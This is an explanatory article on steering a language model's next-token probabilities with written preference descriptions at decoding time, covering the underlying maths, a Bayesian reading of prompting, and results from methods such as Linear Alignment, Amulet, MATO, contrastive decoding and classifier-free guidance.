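# Steering a Language Model's Next-Token Distribution with Written Preferences at Decoding Time

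## Next-token probabilities, preference descriptions and base models

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the text so far. Chat assistants run on such models, and their answers change when the prompt includes a sentence describing the desired answer, such as "answer for a child". One family of methods amplifies this difference as the model writes, without changing the model. These methods run the model with and without the sentence in the prompt, compare the two sets of probabilities, and use the comparison to choose the words of the answer. Researchers classify this work as decoding-time, inference-time or test-time alignment. Decoding is the step that turns probabilities into text, and alignment means making a model behave more as people want.

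### Tokens, logits and softmax

Language models work on tokens, which are short strings of characters: common words, fragments of rarer words, punctuation marks. A fixed list called the vocabulary holds every token a given model can produce, usually tens of thousands of them or more. One run of a text through the network, a forward pass, yields one number for each token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. They can be positive or negative, and they do not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

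p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

Here z_v is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose a user has asked why the sky is blue, and the answer so far reads "Sunlight is". If the vocabulary held only three tokens, "scattered", "made" and "like", with made-up logits of 2, 1 and 0, softmax would give them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the extra factor cancels in the softmax division. Adding an amount a to one token's logit multiplies that token's odds against each of the others by exp(a). A method that adds numbers to logits can therefore be equivalent to one that multiplies probabilities. *Linear Alignment* (Gao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) shifts the logits, while *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding* (OPAD; Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) multiplies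 the probabilities by a correction factor.

### From probabilities to an answer

A decoding method chooses the next token from these probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it would pick "made" in roughly a quarter of draws in the example. Lowering the temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax, makes the top token more probable. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

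The program then appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. It stops when the model produces a special end-of-text token or when the answer reaches a length limit. If x is the question and y_1, y_2, …, y_T are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the steps:

p(y given x) = p(y_1 given x) · p(y_2 given x, y_1) · … · p(y_T given x and all earlier tokens)

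Papers on the subject nearly always work with log-probabilities because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the score of an answer is the sum of the scores of its tokens. Ordinary decoding never revises a token, so an early choice affects everything after it.

Many of these papers use vocabulary from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. *REAR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for instance, describes text generation as a sequence of decisions. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the rule that gives each action its probability. "Policy" in this literature therefore means a model's next-token distribution.

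### The prompt with and without a preference

A preference description, written c from here on, is a sentence or paragraph stating what the answer should be like. It can be as short as "The user is a child", the running example used by Gao and colleagues. In *Amulet*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) use one-line requests for an answer that is, for example, concise, creative or uplifting. Zhu and colleagues write small character sketches for some of their tests, such as a rigorous researcher and a witty talk show host. For general helpfulness and harmlessness, they use a full paragraph on avoiding factual errors, declining dangerous requests and staying on topic. Gao and colleagues had used nearly the same paragraph, which they condensed from suggestions by the language model GPT-4.

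What the methods need is a pair of prompts that differ only in c. Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, use a template that casts the model as an assistant, states the preference it should follow, and then gives the user's question. For the other half of the pair they keep the question and the partial answer and leave the preference out. With the sky example, the parts that matter look like this:

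| Part of the input | With the description | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Follow this preference: the user is a child. | (nothing) |
| Question | Why is the sky blue? | Why is the sky blue? |
| Answer so far | Sunlight is | Sunlight is |

The model's next-token distribution is p_0 (unconditioned) for the right-hand column and p_c (conditioned) for the middle column. Both come from the same network with the same weights, and computing both takes two forward passes per token instead of one.

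As the last row of the table shows, both distributions continue the same partial answer, which the steering has already shaped. Twenty tokens in, p_0 is the model's prediction without the description in the prompt, but it does not predict what the model would have written if the user had never stated a preference. If the answer opened in a childlike tone, p_0 will carry some of that tone too.

For any candidate token v, the log-ratio is log p_c(v) − log p_0(v). It is positive if the description raised the token's probability and negative if the description lowered it. Most of the methods in this field can be written, exactly or roughly, as one formula with a strength s:

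p_s ∝ p_c · (p_c / p_0)^s

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the products must be rescaled to sum to one. At s = 0 the second factor equals 1, leaving p_c. This is plain preference prompting, which only adds the description to the prompt. At s = −1 the p_c terms cancel, leaving p_0. When s is above zero, the formula amplifies the description's effect on the probabilities.

Each research group has its own names for these objects. Readers who go on to the papers may want a key.

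| Work | Name for c | Name for p_0 | Name for p_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, *Linear Alignment* | preference principle | output without the principle | output with the principle |
| Zhu and colleagues, OPAD | principle | unconstrained policy | constrained policy |
| Zhang and colleagues, *Amulet* | preference prompt | base policy | initial policy |
| Zhang and colleagues, *REAR* | preference description | base model's policy | preference-conditioned policy |
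| Luo and colleagues, *MATO* | objective description | base distribution | objective-conditioned branch |

### KL divergence

Several of the methods need a single number for how far apart two distributions are. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence for short:

KL(p_c ‖ p_0) = Σ_v p_c(v) · log( p_c(v) / p_0(v) )

The KL divergence is the average log-ratio, with each token weighted by its probability under p_c. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose the description changes the logits in the toy example from 2, 1 and 0 to 1, 2 and 1. The probabilities of "scattered", "made" and "like" become about 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21, and the KL divergence of p_c from p_0 is 0.43. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.47, so the measure is not symmetric and therefore not strictly a distance.

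The definition also applies to a whole answer. Zhu and colleagues write the divergence between the two distributions over complete answers as the sum, over all positions, of the expected log-ratio at each position. The divergence is infinite if a token has zero probability under p_0 and positive probability under p_c. Softmax never outputs an exact zero, so this does not happen with two runs of the same model unless someone trims the vocabulary first.

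Papers in this area use KL divergence both to penalize a new distribution for moving too far from an old one and to measure how much a preference description has changed the model's predictions.

### Two meanings of "base model"

Developers build a chat model in stages. They first pretrain a network only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The result is often called a base model. It may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions, because both are plausible continuations of the text. Developers then train the network on examples of requests and good responses, which is called instruction tuning, and often train it further on human preferences.

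Papers on steering mostly use "base model" to mean the frozen model a method starts from, whether or not it has had training beyond text prediction. In *REAR*, Zhang and colleagues call Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct their base model, although it is instruction-tuned. Zhu and colleagues use Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct as their two base models, which they say they chose because both are instruction-tuned. In the result tables of *Amulet*, "Base" labels the run in which the model gets the question but no preference. Below, "pretrained model" means a model trained only to predict text, and "reference model" means the frozen model that a method steers.

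Most experiments on this subject use reference models of the second kind, usually instruction-tuned ones with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network, also called weights). The four main models in *Amulet* are typical: Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Some groups also test models as small as half a billion parameters or as large as 72 billion. All of these are small by current standards and have downloadable weights, which suits a method that compares p_c with p_0, since it needs the probabilities of all the candidate tokens at each step. The model name given in a paper doesn't always show which version was used. The main results table in *Amulet* lists "Llama-3.1-8B", the name of the pretrained release, for a model described in the text as the Instruct version. Luo and colleagues give only the bare name, without specifying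 the version.

How to interpret the results depends on which model the method starts from. Zhu and colleagues assume that the model already has the knowledge to answer the request and that it follows a written principle only in part. If the knowledge is missing, they say, the model needs training. Gao and colleagues say the success of their method depends partly on how well the reference model understands the description. A pretrained model may understand it poorly. Such methods are therefore "training-free" only in the sense that the user does no training, since they rely on earlier instruction tuning to make the description work.

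### RLHF and DPO

Two training methods serve as the standard of comparison. The older is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the usual recipe, developers first fine-tune the model on good example answers. They then collect human judgements of which of two answers is better and train a reward model on them, a separate network that scores text. Finally they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, commonly with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). Writing π for the model in training, π_ref for the frozen reference model and r for the reward model's score, the goal of that last step is to maximise

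E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E is the average over questions and over answers drawn from π, and β sets how tight the leash is. Without the KL term the model could drift into odd text that happens to score well. Gao and colleagues point out that PPO keeps four models in play at once, which makes it heavy on hardware.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Its data are pairs of answers to the same question, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, and training minimises the average of

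−log σ( β · log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β · log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] )

with every probability conditional on x. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the model raises the preferred answer, relative to the reference model, by more than it raises the rejected one. DPO is simpler and more stable to train than PPO, but Zhu and colleagues note that it depends heavily on the quality of the pairs. It also contains a log-ratio between two models, much like the one between p_c and p_0, and some of the decoding methods lean on that resemblance.

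### Why not simply retrain

RLHF and DPO normally produce one set of weights for everybody. That works for preferences nearly everyone shares, such as not being told falsehoods, but less well for tone, length or level of difficulty. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, give the example of an expert and a beginner who ask the same question and want different answers, and add that one person's wishes can change from one occasion to the next. One of the test sets that Zhu and colleagues use contains both requests for answers only a doctoral student in the field could follow and requests for answers suited to a primary school pupil, so no single fixed style can satisfy both.

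In *Amulet*, Zhang and colleagues argue that preferences shift with culture, context and time, and that each shift would require a new round of finding out what users want, collecting data and fine-tuning. Xie and colleagues observe that one user's interactions with a system are often too few to learn much from, which is why some training methods pool people into groups.

Training time depends heavily on the method. For an 8-billion-parameter model and two preferences, helpfulness and humour, Luo and colleagues report 143.77 hours for a version of RLHF that needs a separate model for each balance between the two, and 3.4 hours for a supervised method that writes the preferences and their weights into the training prompts. Since 3.4 hours is hardly prohibitive, computing time alone is a weaker argument against training. The variety of possible preferences is a stronger one. When they test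 on a collection of 107 preferences, Luo and colleagues leave out the training-based methods as impractical.

A written description avoids all of this. It needs no data, and anyone can change it in seconds. But putting it in the prompt often changes the answer less than the user wanted, and this problem is the shared starting point of the decoding methods.

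## How a written preference changes the next-token distribution

How much a preference description changes an answer depends on how much p_c, the next-token distribution with the description in the prompt, differs from p_0, the distribution without it.

### Two passes over nearly the same text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which compute a long list of numbers at each token's position, layer after layer. Through a mechanism called attention, the numbers at each position depend partly on those at earlier positions. When a prompt opens with "The user is a child", those words affect the numbers at every later position, including those in the question, the answer so far, and the last position, whose logits become the next-token distribution. A description placed after the question cannot affect the numbers at the question's positions, but it still affects those at every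 position in the answer.

The second forward pass leaves those words out, which removes that influence, so the difference between p_c and p_0 comes from the description and any template words that a program removes with it.

Plain preference prompting needs only the pass with the description, so it adds almost no time. *Amulet* (Zhang et al.) reports 21.33 milliseconds per token on Llama-2-7B-Chat for the bare question and 21.46 with a preference sentence added.

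### A worked example

This example reuses the question about the blue sky, with "Sunlight is" already written, three candidate tokens and new made-up probabilities. In the description, the user is a child.

| Candidate token | p_0 | p_c | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| scattered | 0.70 | 0.60 | −0.15 |
| made | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| like | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1.10 |

The log-ratio for "like" is log(0.15/0.05) = log 3. "Scattered" loses as much probability as "like" gains, 0.10, but its log-ratio is close to zero because 0.10 is a small part of 0.70. Log-ratios measure proportional change, so the largest ones often belong to tokens that were unlikely to begin with.

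Weighting each log-ratio by p_c gives the KL divergence:

KL(p_c ‖ p_0) = 0.60 · (−0.15) + 0.25 · 0 + 0.15 · 1.10 ≈ 0.07

That is a small number for a description that tripled the probability of one token. "Scattered" is still the most probable token, so greedy decoding chooses it with or without the description, and its output doesn't show that the description had any effect. Sampling does show the effect, with "like" now coming up in 3 draws out of 20 instead of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 hides most of the difference again, because "like" then has only a 5% chance under p_c.

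Small shifts in probability add up over an answer. If the same choice came up independently at ten positions, the childlike token would appear at least once in about 40% of answers sampled from p_0 and about 80% of those sampled from p_c.

Published answers sometimes look just like the greedy case. In an example from Luo and colleagues, a model asked for a sentence using the words bench, kid, line, ride and sit wrote "The bench kid line ride sit." It wrote the same sentence when the prompt included four preferences, one of them for vivid imagery. Zhang and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the best phone brand and requested a sycophantic answer. The reply began, as it had without the request, by remarking that the choice can be subjective. When they amplified the difference between p_c and p_0 on the same prompt, the model produced gushing flattery. The request had evidently changed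 the probabilities, but the change did not show in the reply under plain prompting.

### The prompt as evidence about the text

Attention explains how a description can influence later tokens, but not why "the user is a child" should favour "like" over "scattered". The usual explanation is that pretraining text includes encyclopedia entries, forum arguments and picture books, and the next word depends heavily on the kind of document. To predict well, a network has to use the earlier text to narrow down what kind of document it is continuing, who wrote it and for whom.

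Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, worked this idea out mathematically for a related case. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. Their illustration is a prompt with the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". On their account, the examples are evidence that the text follows the pattern of short biographies, in which a nationality comes after a name. In symbols:

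p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

A "concept" is a hidden property of the whole document. The model's prediction is an average over all possible concepts, each weighted by its probability given the prompt. This is Bayesian inference, with the prompt as the evidence that shifts the model's prior weights.

The blue-sky numbers fit this scheme. Suppose there are only two concepts, text for adults and text for children, with the following next-token probabilities.

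| Kind of text | scattered | made | like |
|---|---|---|---|
| For adults | 0.725 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| For children | 0.475 | 0.25 | 0.275 |

A weight of 10% on children's text reproduces p_0 exactly, and a weight of 50% reproduces p_c. In this toy model, the description multiplies the odds of children's text by nine, but half the weight still lies on text for adults. Full certainty that the text is for children would give "like" a probability of 0.275 instead of 0.15. One possible reason plain prompting often falls short is that a single sentence is limited evidence against a strong prior, so the model's prediction is a compromise between the two.

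The answer so far is also evidence about which kind of text is being written. After the model generates "like", Bayes' rule raises the weight on children's text from 10% to 55% in the pass without the description, and from 50% to 92% in the pass with it. If the same choice came up again at the next step, the log-ratio for "like" would be about 0.45, down from 1.10. A log-ratio can therefore shrink because the answer already shows the preference.

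The theorem of Xie and colleagues is much narrower than this picture. Their documents come from hidden Markov models, simple text generators that move between unseen states and emit a token at each one. They assume that the language model has learned the training distribution perfectly and that the concept behind the prompt occurs in training. They then show that, as the number of examples grows, the weight on every wrong concept goes to zero and the prediction becomes optimal, provided that each example carries more information about the concept than the prompt's odd format destroys. The format is odd because real biographies do not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so the prompt is improbable under the training distribution.

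Experiments on a small synthetic dataset agreed with the theory. Networks trained on it learned from examples in the prompt, and they learned better when the examples were longer and more numerous. This ability depended on the hidden concepts in the training data. Larger networks also did better, even when they predicted the training text no more accurately than smaller ones, which the theory does not explain.

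None of this covers a written instruction. "Answer for a child" describes the wanted text without being a sample of it, and it appears only once, whereas the theorem needs many examples. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes later extensions of the Bayesian account, including a result that bounds the error by log(N)/τ, where N is the number of components in the model and τ is the length of the context. If something similar holds for descriptions, a longer one should identify the wanted kind of text better than a single line does.

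### Evidence against the Bayesian reading

On average, a Bayesian system learns nothing from its own output. In the toy model, drawing "like" from p_0 raises the weight on children's text from 10% to 55%, but this happens in only one draw out of 20. "Made" leaves the weight at 10% and "scattered" lowers it to just under 7%, so the average over all draws is still exactly 10%. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

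Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this question on data whose order carries no information, such as repeated coin tosses. They gave models 50 tosses of a biased coin and let them generate more. A Bayesian model's prediction for the next toss should be the same, on average, whether or not it generates other tosses first. With 25 generated tosses, most models stayed close to a reference Bayesian calculation, though GPT-4 was the main exception. With 100, departures were more frequent. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a list of made-up patients with and without a symptom and a disease.

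They conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. They acknowledge that their datasets are small and synthetic by design. Their test also does not apply directly to a preference description, which is not a series of interchangeable data points. Still, their results are a good reason not to take the toy calculation literally. The drift over longer runs may also matter here, because an answer of several hundred tokens is a long run of the model's own output.

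*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) applies the Bayesian account to large models in practical settings, covering both prompting and steering by editing a network's internal activations. For preference descriptions, the account is best treated as a guide to the direction of the shift. It explains why mentioning children makes simple comparisons more likely, but does not predict how much more likely.

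### Pretrained models and the need for a template

If a model continues documents, its predictions depend on what kind of document the prompt resembles. Given only the line "Follow this preference: the user is a child" and then a question, a pretrained model may write a second preference instead of an answer, because the prompt looks like the start of a list of instructions. The preference still changes the next-token probabilities, but part of the change favors tokens typical of instruction lists.

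In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic got around this by showing the model the kind of document they wanted. They took pretrained models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters and put the same 4,600-word text before every query. The text contained fourteen invented conversations in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. They write P(X) for the model's distribution over text and P(X|C) for the distribution given the context C, which correspond to p_0 and p_c.

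To test the effect, they wrote about 200 pairs of responses, covering helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and other qualities, and checked how often the model favoured the better one. The conversations raised accuracy, and larger models did better with them. Harmlessness scores also improved, even though the assistant never resists a harmful request in any of the conversations. They compared responses using a log-ratio, log[P(a|q)/P(a)], which measures how much the question q raises the probability of the response a.

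The prompt's benefit depended on model size. On two sets of Python programming problems, it made the smaller models worse and the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters better. Askell and colleagues presume that it confused the smaller models. The prompt also reduced toxicity more in larger models' continuations of toxic opening text, with the bigger reductions appearing at around 12 billion parameters.

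According to a footnote in the same paper, the group never tested the pretrained models in conversation without a prompt, because they would be unlikely to keep to the dialogue format or stop at the end of a turn. The shortest prompt tested was a single example conversation, which did worse than the full fourteen. If a program computes p_0 on a pretrained model by removing the whole conversational frame, the log-ratio combines the effect of the preference with the effect of being in a conversation at all, and amplifying it would amplify both. It is safer to keep the conversational frame in both passes and remove only the sentence that states the preference.

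With a pretrained model, it may also help to write the preference as a fact about the document. For example, a heading such as "From a science book for six-year-olds" does precede simple explanations in real documents. This suggestion follows from the Bayesian reading, but Askell and colleagues' experiments, which used long example conversations, do not test it.

Instruction tuning removes most of the difficulty, because it trains the model to treat a description as an instruction. It also gives the model a default style of answer, usually polite, orderly and fairly long, which a description has to counteract. These models are also trained with a specific template, which puts special markers around the user's turn, and they perform less predictably without it.

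### What plain preference prompting achieves

Luo and colleagues used plain prompting as a baseline for MATO, their method for handling several preferences at once. They paired each of 945 questions with four preferences from their collection. GPT-4o then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on each preference, using a rubric written for that preference. An answer succeeds fully if all four scores are at least 3. They repeated the scoring with a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for all but the largest model. Each cell below gives the result without the preference descriptions and then with them.

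| Model | All four met (GPT-4o) | All four met (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | Average score (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.14 → 0.19 | 0.05 → 0.08 | 2.58 → 2.78 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.21 → 0.31 | 0.09 → 0.13 | 2.78 → 3.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34 → 0.66 | 0.21 → 0.42 | 3.36 → 3.97 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.43 → 0.70 | 0.25 → 0.47 | 3.66 → 4.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.48 → 0.78 | – | 3.81 → 4.24 |

Prompting alone substantially raises the share of answers that satisfy all four preferences on the two 8-billion-parameter models, but raises it by only five percentage points on Qwen3-0.6B. The larger models also start higher, probably because the collection includes preferences such as correct grammar, politeness and trustworthiness, which a competent answer meets without being asked. The measured share depends heavily on the judge. With the descriptions in the prompt, Qwen3-8B satisfies all four preferences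 in 70% of answers according to GPT-4o and in fewer than half according to Claude. By both judges' scores, the descriptions help, and they help the larger models more.

The descriptions did not make the answers less useful. When GPT-4o scored how well each answer dealt with the original request, adding the descriptions changed the average score by no more than 0.03 points for any of the four smaller models.

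Zhang and colleagues ran the same kind of baseline for Amulet and found a much smaller effect. They tested eight qualities, one at a time, on four main models and four sets of questions, using sentences of the form "Your answer should be concise as much as possible". A reward model, ArmoRM-8B, scored the answers for instruction-following. Averaging the scores over the question sets gives 32 comparisons, one for each quality and model, between the question alone and the question with the preference sentence. In 23 of them, the sentence raised the score by 0.01 or left it unchanged.

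The exceptions vary across models. "Concise" raised Qwen2-7B from 0.41 to 0.47, and "sycophantic" raised Llama-2-7B from 0.34 to 0.42 but left Llama-3.1-8B at 0.34. There is also no clear trend with model size. On one question set, Qwen2-0.5B gained 0.02 or 0.03 on each of four qualities, more than most of the 7-billion-parameter models gained, while Llama-3.2-1B lost 0.01 or 0.02 on each.

### Why the gains differ so much

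The choice of models explains little of the difference between the two sets of experiments, since both include Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-1B, though possibly in different versions. Llama-3.1-8B nearly doubled its rate of full success in one set and gained between 0 and 0.04 in the other. Llama-3.2-1B improved in one set and got worse in the other.

Part of the gap comes from counting results against a threshold, which can turn a modest improvement into a success. An answer whose weakest score rises from 2 to 3 goes from failure to full success. Llama-3.1-8B's average score rose by 0.61 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 15% of the range. That is smaller than the rise from 34% to 66%, but still far larger than a gain of 0.01 on a measure where the best result of any method was 0.69.

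The scorers also had different information. GPT-4o had a rubric that defined each score for the preference in question, while ArmoRM gives a general rating for following instructions, which could miss a slight change in tone. But the rating does respond to tone, because amplifying the same sentences raised Llama-3.1-8B's average for "creative" from 0.34 to 0.56. The opening of the phone-brand answer also did not become more sycophantic, so at least some of the small gains reflect small changes in the text.

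The wording of the requests may matter most. Many of the preferences that Luo and colleagues use include specific details, such as a reader familiar with public spaces or a real-world scenario. "Creative" and "uplifting" are single adjectives without such detail, and "verbose" adds little because chat models already write at length. "Concise" is also a single adjective, but it runs against this default, and it produced some of the largest gains. The questions seem to matter less, because Zhang and colleagues found similarly small gains on most of their four question sets.

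These explanations remain guesses, since neither group applied both scorers to the same answers. It would be easy to test them by running the one-line requests and the detailed descriptions on the same questions and applying both scorers to all the answers.

In their discussion of limitations, Zhang and colleagues say that Amulet needs a description that already improves the answer somewhat on its own, and they advise users to rewrite a description that has no visible effect. Rewriting is also the easiest remedy for someone who is only prompting.

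### Sensitivity to wording

The effect of a rewrite depends on which part of the prompt it changes. Luo and colleagues wrote three versions of the template around a preference, varying only the surrounding instruction, the labels and the order of the parts. They kept the preference's name and text word for word. For each version, they ranked the preferences by the log-ratio summed over the answer. The rankings agreed with those from the original template at rates of 0.94 and 0.91.

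For instruction-tuned models, the wrapper seems to matter little, at least for determining which preference an answer favours most. The test doesn't measure the size of the shift, which could double without changing a ranking, or the effect of rewording the preference itself. For example, "The user is a child", "use short words" and "explain it as you would to a six-year-old" might produce quite different distributions.

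Older results are mixed on how much a prompt's phrasing and layout affect pretrained models. Askell and colleagues initially included several paraphrases of many test questions, but dropped them because the variation rarely caused problems for the large models. But on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, formatting details changed accuracy much more than their long prompt did, and adding the prompt did not make the models less sensitive to format. In Xie and colleagues' synthetic experiments, reordering the examples in a prompt was enough to change the results.

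Written preferences also give poor control over how strongly a quality appears in the answer. Luo and colleagues wrote numerical weights into the prompt to trade helpfulness against humour, but the answers did not spread evenly between the two. Amulet's preference sentences already use the phrase "as much as possible" for each quality, which leaves little room for stronger wording.

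## Amplifying the change with a strength setting

Instead of rewording the description, a program can amplify the change it makes. At each step the program takes every token's log-ratio, multiplies it by a number s, and adds the result to the token's log-probability under p_c:

log p_s(v) = log p_c(v) + s · [log p_c(v) − log p_0(v)] + constant

The constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Removing the logarithms gives the strength formula:

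p_s(v) ∝ p_c(v) · (p_c(v) / p_0(v))^s

Programs usually work on the logits, with z_s = (1 + s) · z_c − s · z_0. The result is the same because a token's logit and its log-probability differ by the same amount for every token.

### The three-token example at different strengths

| s | scattered | made | like |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (description removed) | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0 (plain prompting) | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
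| 1 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.87 |

Each increase of 1 in s multiplies the odds of "like" against "scattered" by 3.5, the same factor by which the description changes them from p_0 to p_c. Greedy decoding chose "scattered" with or without the description, but it switches to "like" when s passes about 1.1. "Made" has a log-ratio of zero, yet its probability falls to 5% at s = 3 because "like" takes up most of the total probability.

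Values between −1 and 0 give a weaker effect than plain prompting. Values below −1 shift the distribution away from the description, and at s = −2 the probability of "like" drops to under 2%.

### Rare tokens and the plausibility cutoff

Because the formula works on ratios, a token that was nearly impossible can gain more than any sensible one. Suppose the vocabulary also contains a fragment of computer code, and the description happens to raise its probability from 0.0001 to 0.001. Under plain prompting, it appears once in a thousand draws. But its ratio is 10, compared with 3 for "like", so its share grows to about 1% at s = 1, 5% at s = 2 and 18% at s = 3. It overtakes "like" a little above s = 4 and reaches 73% at s = 5.

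A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so there may be many such fragments. Twenty fragments with a combined probability of 2% under p_c would have about four fifths of the probability at s = 3.

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) ran into this problem in *Contrastive Decoding* with a different pair of distributions. They compared a large model with a small one from the same family, such as OPT-13B with OPT-125M, and favoured tokens that the large model rated as more probable than the small one did. Small models are more prone to repetition and drift, so subtracting their predictions should remove some of both. The score was the log-ratio alone, which the strength formula approaches as s becomes very large. In one example, the fragment "NetMessage" scored higher than "1961", a sensible next token, even though the large model gave "NetMessage" a probability of only three in a billion.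 The score also undervalued easy tokens. After "unic", both models gave the rest of "unicorn" a probability of about 0.99, so its log-ratio was almost zero.

Their remedy was to discard implausible tokens before looking at the ratios. Applied to a preference description, the rule keeps a token only if

p_c(v) ≥ α · (the highest probability of any token under p_c)

With α = 0.1, the value Li and colleagues used throughout, the cutoff in the blue-sky example is 0.06. This keeps "like" and removes the code fragment at any strength setting. When the model is nearly certain of the next token, only that token passes the cutoff, so steering has no effect at that step.

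The cutoff can discard even tokens that the description makes much more likely. If the description had raised the probability of "like" from 0.001 to 0.05, a fifty-fold increase, the cutoff would still have removed it. With the cutoff in place, the strength setting can only reorder tokens that plain prompting already makes fairly plausible.

### Contrasting two prompts

Comparing one model's predictions under two prompts predates contrastive decoding. In *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) used this comparison to reduce a chosen quality in a model's output. Before the text, they added a line saying that it contained, for instance, rude or disrespectful language, and looked for words that the line made more probable. They then multiplied each word's ordinary probability by a factor between 0 and 1 that depended on the difference between the two probabilities.

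The method subtracts the probabilities directly, without taking logarithms, so rare tokens carry little weight. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.001 counts as 0.0009, while the rise of "like" in the example counts as 0.10. The method also relies on the model's ability to recognise the quality. When Schick and colleagues asked models directly whether a text had one of six undesirable attributes, the smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance, while the 11-billion-parameter T5 was right 87.3% of the time.

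Li and colleagues also point out that contrastive decoding becomes an older rule for dialogue systems if its two models are identical but one is given less of the context. That rule picks the reply that is more probable given the conversation than it would be without it.

### Classifier-free guidance

In language models, the strength formula is known as classifier-free guidance, a name taken from image generation. An image generator follows a caption more closely if a separate classifier, which estimates how well an image fits the caption, reweights its output. For tokens, the reweighted distribution would be proportional to p_0(v) · P(c given v)^γ, where γ is the guidance strength. Bayes' rule makes the classifier unnecessary, because P(c given v) is proportional to p_c(v)/p_0(v). Substituting gives p_0 · (p_c/p_0)^γ, which is the strength formula with γ = 1 + s. The log-ratio therefore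 estimates how well a token fits the description, using only the model's own probabilities, and can be treated as a reward.

Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023) applied this method to text in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*. Language models don't need the special training that image generators do, in which the caption is sometimes missing, because they can already continue a text with or without its beginning.

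Their main tests covered 15 pretrained models from the GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA families on nine standard benchmarks, at s = 0.5. To compute p_0 they dropped everything in the prompt except its last token. The tests therefore amplify the effect of the whole question, which is quite different from amplifying a preference about the answer. Some of the scores, without guidance and then with it:

| Benchmark | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-65B |
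|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 73.6 → 81.3 | 79.1 → 84.0 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 66.3 → 75.4 | 95.1 → 96.6 |
| HellaSwag (sensible continuations) | 73.0 → 76.9 | 84.1 → 86.3 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 73.1 → 71.8 | 84.8 → 83.0 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 56.0 → 52.7 | 73.3 → 71.8 |
| WinoGrande (what a word refers to) | 67.1 → 65.5 | 77.4 → 76.1 |

WinoGrande scores fell for all 15 models. Sanchez and colleagues describe the gains as consistent except on WinoGrande and the harder part of ARC, a science test, and say they don't know why these two differ. But scores for all four LLaMA models also fell on BoolQ and TriviaQA, which they don't list as exceptions.

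Strong guidance also hurt performance on longer outputs. On school-level arithmetic problems with written-out reasoning, a low strength produced more answers in a valid format and more correct ones, but accuracy dropped when s exceeded 0.5. On programming tasks, a 350-million-parameter code model solved 11.0% on the first attempt without guidance, 11.8% at s = 0.1 and 8.6% at s = 1. With a hundred attempts per task, every strength tested lowered the share of tasks solved. Guidance probably makes the attempts more alike, so extra attempts are less likely to find a solution the others missed.

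The experiment closest to preference steering used GPT4All-J, a model tuned as an assistant. Such models take a system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation to set the assistant's behaviour. Sanchez and colleagues changed a few words of the default system prompt, for example asking for "a sad response" instead of "an appropriate response", and used the unchanged default as the baseline. They sampled combinations of 25 edited system prompts and 46 user requests, and generated two answers for each, one by plain prompting and one with a guidance strength γ picked at random from 1 to 6. Volunteers who did not know which answer was which chose the one that better followed the system prompt and the one that better answered the request.

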